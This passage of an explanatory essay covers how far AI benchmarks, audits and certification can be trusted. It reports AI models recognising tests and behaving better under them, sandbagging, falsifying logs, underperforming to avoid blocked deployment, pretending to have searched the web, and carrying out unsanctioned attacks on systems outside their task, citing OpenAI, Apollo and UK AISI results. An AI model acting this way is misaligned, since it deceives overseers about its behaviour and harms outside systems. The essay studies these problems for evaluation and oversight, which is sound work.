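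Some vendors measure a system's performance by how much users change its drafts. *KnowBench* (2026), from the medical software company Knowtex, covers more than a million signed patient encounters in 13 specialties and reports a score of 97.99 per cent for the effort the company's system saves clinicians on documentation. The measure uses real work and needs no separate graders. But a clinician who signs a draft without reading it also leaves it unchanged, so careless use can raise the score. In a summary of 300 words, correcting one wrong dose changes about a third of 1 per cent of the text, however dangerous the mistake. Knowtex also uses the same measurement to train the system, which can reward drafts that clinicians accept even when they are wrong, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The company's figure would be more convincing alongside an independent check of a random sample of signed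 notes.

Human review costs money for as long as it continues. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes it as an expensive substitute for the information that benchmarks do not provide before deployment, and notes that results from one organisation do not easily apply to another. A second hospital with the same software but different patients and record-keeping would have to repeat much of the review.

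## Whether a system behaves under test as it does in use

The hospital's seventh premise is that the software handles a record on an ordinary night shift as carefully as an item that looks like part of a test. Leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. If they behave differently when they detect a test, a safety score may reflect only that behavior.

### Capability and propensity

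A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in more than one way. The hospital's model may be able to check every drug in a record against the patient's allergies, yet often skip the check when the record is long.

A good result on a capability test shows that a system can do at least what the test required. A model that repairs a program without copying the answer has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure proves less, because a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, can make the score lower than the model's real ability.

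A behavioural test has to support a forecast of how often something will happen. The argument from the test to the forecast has four premises:

1. The system misbehaved in a certain share of test runs.
2. The grader noticed misbehaviour when it occurred.
3. The test situations resemble those the system will meet in use.
4. In such situations the system acts the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.
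5. Therefore it will misbehave in about the same share of cases in use.

Every benchmark has to meet something like premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 is true if the system cannot recognise a test, or if it can but behaves no differently. Evidence that the system recognises tests rules out only the first possibility.

### Two models with the same safety score

Suppose that two models each misbehave in 1 per cent of test runs. One never recognises a test. The other recognises 90 per cent of them and behaves perfectly when it does, but misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not. If a is the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, t its misbehaviour rate in those runs and u its rate in the others, then

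measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

| | Never recognises tests | Recognises most tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised (a) | 0% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises a test (t) | Does not arise | 0% |
| Misbehaviour otherwise (u) | 1% | 10% |
| Measured rate | 1% | 1% |
| Rate in use, if it never mistakes use for a test | 1% | 10% |

A larger test would only measure the same 1 per cent more precisely. The 3/n rule for rare failures does not help either, because it assumes the trials resemble real use.

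Testers can try to tell the models apart by counting only the runs in which a model showed no sign of recognising the test. In 1,000 runs, all 10 of the second model's failures fall among the 100 in which it did not recognise the test, and counting only those 100 gives the correct failure rate of 10 per cent. But if the testers can identify only half of the 900 runs in which it did recognise the test, they count 10 failures in 550 runs, or 1.8 per cent. That is higher than the 1 per cent rate across all 1,000 runs, but it still understates the risk more than fivefold.

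Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it has detected that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. In that case the test exaggerates the danger.

Training can produce a model that behaves well generally or one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a developer who rewards good behaviour only in recognisable tests gives both models the same reward.

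### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its stated reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked models questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and newer models from each company did better than older ones.

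These figures depend on the method. Questions that work well for one model can understate another's ability by up to 0.08. The models also judged records differently depending on which model had written the replies, which explained about 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings of real use. Asking a model whether it is being tested may also prompt the suspicion, so a model that can pick out a test when asked may never consider the possibility while it works.

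Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can use a second model to search this reasoning for remarks about being tested, which catches suspicions the model raises without being asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their alignment tests checked whether the model would depart from its developer's intentions, for example by covertly pursuing its own goals, known as scheming.

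| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Alignment tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Alignment tests for exploiting the scoring rule | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

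GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test when asked, but mentioned being tested much less often in its reasoning. These mentions therefore give only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. Asking directly may overestimate this, because the answers seemed to depend mostly on obvious features such as exam-style wording, and a model can answer an exam-style question without inferring from the wording that it is being tested.

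Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the model is processing a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite studies that did this with several families of open models. A probe may detect that a model recognizes a test even when the model's output never mentions it, but it may also detect wording that tests have in common.

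### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had grown during one experimental training run. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the run was part of training OpenAI's o3 and came before any safety training. It trained the model for capability, on tasks that included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

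The rise shows only that awareness was present. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that awareness affected how often the released version of o3 misbehaved. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments on other models in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed. These interventions are better evidence of causation than remarks in a model's reasoning, although they may also disturb other things. Awareness has therefore changed behaviour in some models, but these findings do not establish how much it changes any particular score.

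Greater awareness did not simply make o3 behave better. Its rate of misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests fluctuated during the capability training without a clear overall change. Two of those tests then moved in opposite directions between the end of that training and release:

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
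| Underperforming when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The researchers could not yet tell whether the first result, which looks like a success, came from the model learning to act well for good reasons or from it no longer writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Training that improves a safety score can therefore also make the score harder to interpret.

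### GPT-6 Astra's safety results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes results from Apollo. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

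OpenAI also had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of attempts and Sol's in only 2.8 per cent, so Astra might have behaved better because it more often recognised that it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Awareness shown in the reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, though awareness that did not appear there still could.

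*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI treats some of Astra's behaviour as good news when it may be a warning sign. The evidence does not settle this dispute, because none of these figures shows whether recognising a test changed what Astra did.

### An outside test with the opposite result

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models supplied all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

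The Institute had reason to look for this, because models had recently attacked real open-source projects through the software supply chain, the shared code that many other programs depend on. OpenAI also reports that the Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in an earlier exercise with live internet access. The instructions had not explained how the agents could use the internet, which the Institute thinks may have contributed.

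The wording of the instructions also made a large difference in the simulations. The system card reports out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

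Most of the other tests had favoured Astra:

| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted service outside the assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looking for a way round a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifying data labels | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Carrying out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation | UK AI Security Institute | Less often | More often |

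The first and last rows both concern attacks outside the permitted scope, yet they put the models in opposite order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agree only weakly, and here a reader who saw only one result would have predicted the other wrongly. The effect of the stricter instructions suggests that Astra may respect explicit limits much better than implied ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's planted service also tested an implied limit.

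Evaluation awareness also makes the Institute's result uncertain. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, the result overstates the danger. The Institute replies that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then gone out of scope. In early September, the Institute was still testing how much Astra's suspicions affected its actions.

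### Release decisions based on behavioural tests

OpenAI uses behavioural tests to decide whether to deploy a model. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must now pass before staff can use it. It also presents Astra's results as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI released Astra in September with extra monitoring.

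In the system card, OpenAI warns that a test without failures does not show that Astra will respect every restriction in other settings. It therefore considered those results alongside its workplace tests and its simulation of staff coding tasks, both of which still showed some failures.

A bad result on a behavioural test is usually easier to act on than a good one. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can get a misleadingly good score. Recognising the test makes a score misleadingly bad only if the model misbehaves because it believes nothing in the test is real. The developer can investigate that possibility before releasing the model, but a misleadingly good score gives the developer no reason to delay.

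### Tests built from real use

If models recognise tests by their format, testers can use material that was never written as a test. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the previous model and remove identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
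3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of bad replies of each kind as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.38 per cent for real use. It mentioned grading or oversight in 0.076 per cent of them.

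The team, all at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. They measured error as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller:

error factor = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

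A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well. It was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds, and the simulations were no better on average. The simulations were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, which is where a forecast is most useful. Their worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software.

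The method misses most rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also cannot reveal problems that arise only when people use a new feature.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers seldom have access to such conversations, because developers keep them private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9 per cent of the time. An independent tester could use forecasts like these as a rough check on a developer's claims.

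### More realistic scenarios

Agents are harder to test in this way because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real session and a simulated one and was asked to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had them, about the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

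Testers have to repeat this work as models improve. In OpenAI's later simulation with Astra, the judge chose the simulated session 42.6 per cent of the time. Realism is hardest to achieve for the most dangerous situations, because they rarely appear in ordinary records. Testers have to invent them, and a model may find invented situations easier to recognise as tests.

### Comparing forecasts with behaviour after release

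Premise 4 is about behaviour outside tests, so the most direct way to check it is to record a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. But if the grader misses the same kind of deception in both the simulation and real use, the forecast and observed rates will agree and both will be too low.

The hospital can do a small version of this itself. Before installing an update, staff could rerun 400 of last month's requests in their original form and count the unacceptable summaries. A month later, reviewers could judge 400 random summaries from the wards by the same standard. If the first check found 8 bad summaries and the second found 20, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 per cent of the time. The managers would still need to find out whether the system had behaved differently under test or the records had changed.

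## Who runs the test, who reports it and what the result may decide

The hospital's eighth premise is that someone its managers can rely on has reported the result in full. The vendor knows most about its own test and gains most from a good score. An outside tester has less reason to overstate the product's performance, but may have little access to it and may need the vendor's permission to publish.

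### What each tester can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were testing frontier AI at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. A few received a model early or saw some of the developer's internal material, usually under a confidential contract.

| Tester | What it can see | What it may publish | Who pays |
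|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased versions and training data | Whatever it chooses | The developer |
| Commissioned evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research | The model's outputs, and sometimes its reasoning and a few internal documents | What the contract allows | Philanthropists, developers or both |
| Independent body with public access, such as a charity | What any customer sees | All its results | The body itself or its donors |
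| Government institute | Sometimes more than other outsiders see | Usually little, though the UK institute publishes more than most | Taxpayers |

Even with early access, an evaluator works within limits the developer sets. Test periods rarely last more than a few weeks, and Apollo Research had only three days for its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. Providers have also updated models during a test, or substituted weaker versions when their computers were busy. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot ask those testers what they found.

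Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften criticism even if the developer pays them nothing. Government institutes have their own budgets, but companies have taken part in their tests voluntarily. The British and American institutes have still found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The public may learn few of the details, so such work can make a product safer without giving a buyer much evidence about it.

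### Why published results are not enough

Developers rarely publish enough detail for a reader to tell how they ran a test, whether the result holds in other settings, or whether they left out a bad result. More disclosure would help, but Brundage and colleagues think it cannot solve the problem, because developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full account of how a filter blocks requests about weapons would help people bypass it. A developer may also use its riskiest models only inside the company, where no customer can test them.

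They therefore propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Auditors would check particular claims, such as that a company completed a safety test before release, and assess the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Accountants already audit company finances in a similar way.

The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

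- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while staff or a particular customer use a version with fewer restrictions.
- The company changes a filter, an instruction or a tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it over a long series of actions with tools.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can steal the model from the company's servers and run it without any safeguards.

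A benchmark score might be out of date in the second case, and would have no bearing at all on the fourth.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column shows when, as of January 2026, they expected each level to be feasible.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | What they may still miss | Cost | Feasible |
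|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and lasting concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
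| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision in the company | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The computing hardware and tamper-evident records, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

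At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its release procedure. AAL-2 is the lowest level that gives much support to the hospital's eighth premise, because it is the first at which auditors can expect to catch a company that reports only its best results.

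The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety. Auditors could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. A vendor that advertised an "AAL-2 product" would therefore be telling buyers how closely the auditors had looked, but not what they found.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging work among the first AAL-1 audits. The later dates in the table depend on investment in new methods, including ways to protect trade secrets during an audit. AAL-2 could become feasible on time without any company commissioning such an audit.

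Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could gain business from auditing, which is a reason for caution about their claim that the industry needs more audits. Their account of evaluators' limited access and dependence on developers is more credible because it reflects badly on their own field.

### Why findings should lapse

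An audit describes a system at one point in time. If a vendor updates its software every month and an audit takes three months, the report may describe a product three updates old. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. When one of these changes materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

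Auditors might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and its training decisions whenever it releases a model or has a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks for changes in the statistical fingerprint of a model's answers, which lets outsiders detect some unannounced updates.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should suspend its certificate. If every spelling correction did, buyers would soon ignore the warnings, but a small change to a filter can matter more than a new model. Aviation and information security already make certificates depend on continued compliance. However, AI developers change their products far more often, and experts have not agreed on what should trigger a new review.

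### The trust gap and the case for certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders have no independent and comparable evidence of the results of companies' safety work, however careful that work may be. It attributes this "trust gap" to three causes: buyers cannot tell trustworthy systems from those that only appear trustworthy, evaluators concentrate on models instead of what happens when people use them, and existing measures track harm much better than benefit. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

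The first cause is an example of what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. Suppose a trustworthy product costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, an untrustworthy one is worth $40, and the two are equally common. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average value, so makers of the trustworthy product lose money and leave the market.

A reliable certificate could prevent this. If it costs the maker $10 per sale and convinces buyers that the product is worth $100, the maker earns $10. But certifiers make mistakes. Suppose they pass every trustworthy product and a share q of the others. A certified product is then worth, on average,

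value = (100 + 40q) / (1 + q)

If certifiers pass 40 per cent of the untrustworthy products, the value is about $83, which does not cover the trustworthy maker's total cost of $90. The maker breaks even when certifiers pass 20 per cent, so in this example a certificate keeps trustworthy products on the market only if certifiers reject at least 80 per cent of the untrustworthy ones.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, NIST's risk management framework and HELM Safety, a set of safety benchmarks. Most did well on internal procedures or measurement. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme for consumers, got the top mark for giving buyers a usable signal. The ratings are the team's judgements, so another team might have rated some instruments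 differently.

As a remedy, the paper proposes independent certification with several tiers, modeled on those of LEED, a rating system for green buildings in which a building can earn a certificate without excelling at everything. Adoption is expected to follow the example of SOC 2, a standard for protecting customers' data that no law required but that large companies began to demand from their suppliers. A group of hospitals could likewise refuse to buy uncertified AI software.

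Certification of this kind would be more relevant to the hospital's decision than an audit of the developer would be. Frontier AI auditing leaves out firms that only build products on someone else's model, and the hospital's vendor may be one of them. Certifiers would look at the product in its setting, including who uses it and what happens to patients. But they would have trouble examining the underlying model unless someone had audited its developer, so a buyer might need both certification and an audit.

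Critics may object that the measurements needed for certification do not exist yet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and check. This is a good answer for the lowest tier but less convincing for the higher tiers, which require evidence of benefit, because the paper itself finds no mature and widely used way to measure benefit.

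### Cost, capture and box-ticking

An audit costs about the same whether the developer has many customers or few. A $450,000 audit shared among 1,000 hospitals comes to $450 each, much less than each would spend investigating the developer on its own. For a start-up with ten customers, the same audit would cost $45,000 per customer. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might abandon a product because they could not afford even the lowest level of audit. They would match the level to the risk and expect automation to reduce some costs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues base their lowest tier on evidence that many companies already collect.

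Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor in that position risks losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee if it objects to the accounts. Both papers recommend strict rules on conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the result, keep auditing separate from consulting, and require people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

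Even under these rules, auditors still want to be hired again. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's income counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into other sources of money, such as insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers that cover AI have a financial reason to want accurate findings, because they pay when something goes wrong, but some insurers already exclude AI from their policies. Evidence on how well any of these arrangements works is limited, and the paper does not choose between them.

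Changing who pays does less to prevent box-ticking. US audit inspectors have repeatedly found that financial auditors followed procedures closely but risked missing larger problems. A fixed checklist also becomes a target for AI developers, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues would set standard criteria but let auditors choose their methods and pursue whatever they find. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from careless ones. This body would help only if it had enough expertise, and frontier safety testing probably employs only a few hundred people full time.

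Even good auditors may leave the public with too much confidence. People often assume that a financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts are correct. An AI certificate could cause the same misunderstanding, especially if a vendor displays the certifier's logo without listing what the certificate excludes.

### Benchmarks that outsiders run in public

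Some organisations test AI products without asking the developers for special access. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a benchmark that anyone can inspect. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the plan, which is to ask leading models the same questions every day and publish the results. Fact-checkers judge the answers on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the fact-checkers look for |
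|---|---|
| Factuality | Correct claims and a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, and honesty about uncertainty |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Consistency | The same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balanced answers to questions that matter in a democracy |

Full Fact has published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which it had planned for mid-October 2026. The report covers ten weeks of models' answers to 22 questions, and staff graded the answers by hand. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But some gave old figures as current or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

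TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the five models tested (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) and gives some of their mistakes. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked how many migrants had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals but not those on 1 August, so its answer of 12,210 was slightly too high. A grader who checked only whether the figure looked plausible would have missed the error.

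Daily repetition makes this benchmark good at detecting inconsistency. Over 70 days, it collects up to 1,540 answers from each model, but to only 22 questions. If a model reliably got 80 per cent of those questions right, the margin of error for similar questions in general would be about 17 percentage points either way. The results are therefore better for showing what kinds of mistakes chatbots make than for choosing between chatbots.

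Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers in an appendix, so anyone can challenge its grading. But a developer could also use the appendix to correct those 22 answers without making its chatbot more accurate on anything else. New questions in later reports would reduce this problem but make the reports harder to compare.

In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months. Its staff had asked chatbots about claims they were already checking, many of them false, so the figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions.

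Outsiders cannot always check an independent test. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a test by Forum AI, a start-up that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Forum AI judged that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have come from the other two criteria, which leave more room for judgement. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Without those data, readers have to trust Forum AI much as they would have to trust a developer that tested its own system.

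A tester can reduce such disputes by using a standard that others already accept. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official government information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were right, but the chatbots rarely admitted that they did not know something. Smaller models often did about as well as large, expensive ones. The institute's director of research called for more independent benchmarks and warned governments against long contracts with whichever supplier is currently ahead.

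### Where the law relies on tests

In *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Branford and Kraft read the EU AI Act as requiring developers to benchmark the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. On this reading, a test result helps decide whether a company may sell a high-risk system. The Act also requires companies to monitor these systems after release and report serious incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

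The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives outside evaluators a larger role. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but by their account a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception may also matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

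American state laws cover less, according to the same paper. It compares the risks that auditors should examine with those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act:

| Risk | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour by the system | Partly covered | Covered |
| Theft of models or data | Covered | Covered |
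| Social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot | Not covered | Partly covered |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is non-binding advice for testers.

If a law specifies only a quality, such as accuracy, a developer can choose a benchmark that makes its product look good. Naming a particular benchmark in the law has a different problem, because every developer will prepare for it, and it may turn out to be faulty or too easy before anyone can amend the law. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within months, much faster than most parliaments could amend a law. A law could instead have a public body choose and replace the tests, but that body would need technical staff, whom governments find hard to recruit.

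### The warning from the Commission's own researchers

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and five colleagues reviewed about 110 studies from the previous ten years on the shortcomings of benchmarks. All seven work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They warn against trusting benchmarks too much as regulators start to use them more. Many of the faults they list are familiar, such as contamination, poor documentation and weak construct validity. They add that a single automatic test of a text model is a poor guide to systems that also handle images and sound and that work with people and other software.

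The European Commission's summary *AI benchmarking* (2025) lists conditions that a benchmark should meet before people rely on it. Its builders should define the tasks and the scoring clearly, document their work, include different cultural perspectives, and update the test as models improve. They should examine errors and unintended effects as well as performance. The summary also gives policymakers a role in assessing which benchmarks meet these conditions.

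Eriksson and colleagues looked for studies that discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review cannot show what share of benchmarks is sound. It supports checking each benchmark before a regulator uses it, but not rejecting them all.

### Whose standards a benchmark sets

Branford and Kraft argue that better measurement would not solve every problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer. Once many researchers adopt a benchmark, its builders' decisions become the standard for everyone else. For example, researchers widely used Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, to measure toxic language despite its known biases. Models then got better at avoiding what the service labelled toxic, whether or not the people affected would have agreed with the label.

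What benchmarks cover affects both users and researchers. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Most popular benchmarks also test only English. A developer has little reason to pay for better data in another language if it won't raise the developer's score. Other researchers may overlook results on that language, so the people who work on it must either compete for the usual scores or accept less recognition.

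Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression to describe these effects. They argue that the effects amount to structural injustice, which can arise from many reasonable decisions without anyone intending harm. For example, a researcher who uses the standard benchmark to get a paper published is acting sensibly, but also makes that benchmark harder to avoid. Branford and Kraft place more of the responsibility on large companies because they have more power to change the practice.

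Branford and Kraft give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI funded. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI released its model o3, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Secret funding does not show that anyone inflated a score, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But readers would have judged o3's result differently if they had known who paid for the test, so benchmark builders should disclose their funders when they publish.

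Branford and Kraft argue that although anyone may publish a new benchmark, few become standards. They answer the objection that frontier research is expensive whatever people measure by arguing that it looks so expensive partly because the field defines progress by scores that only rich laboratories can reach. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much useful work the present system has prevented. Amsterdam's overview of language models shows that a buyer can set some of its own standards, though the city still relied on other people's benchmarks to measure factuality.

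### Why an imperfect common test may still help

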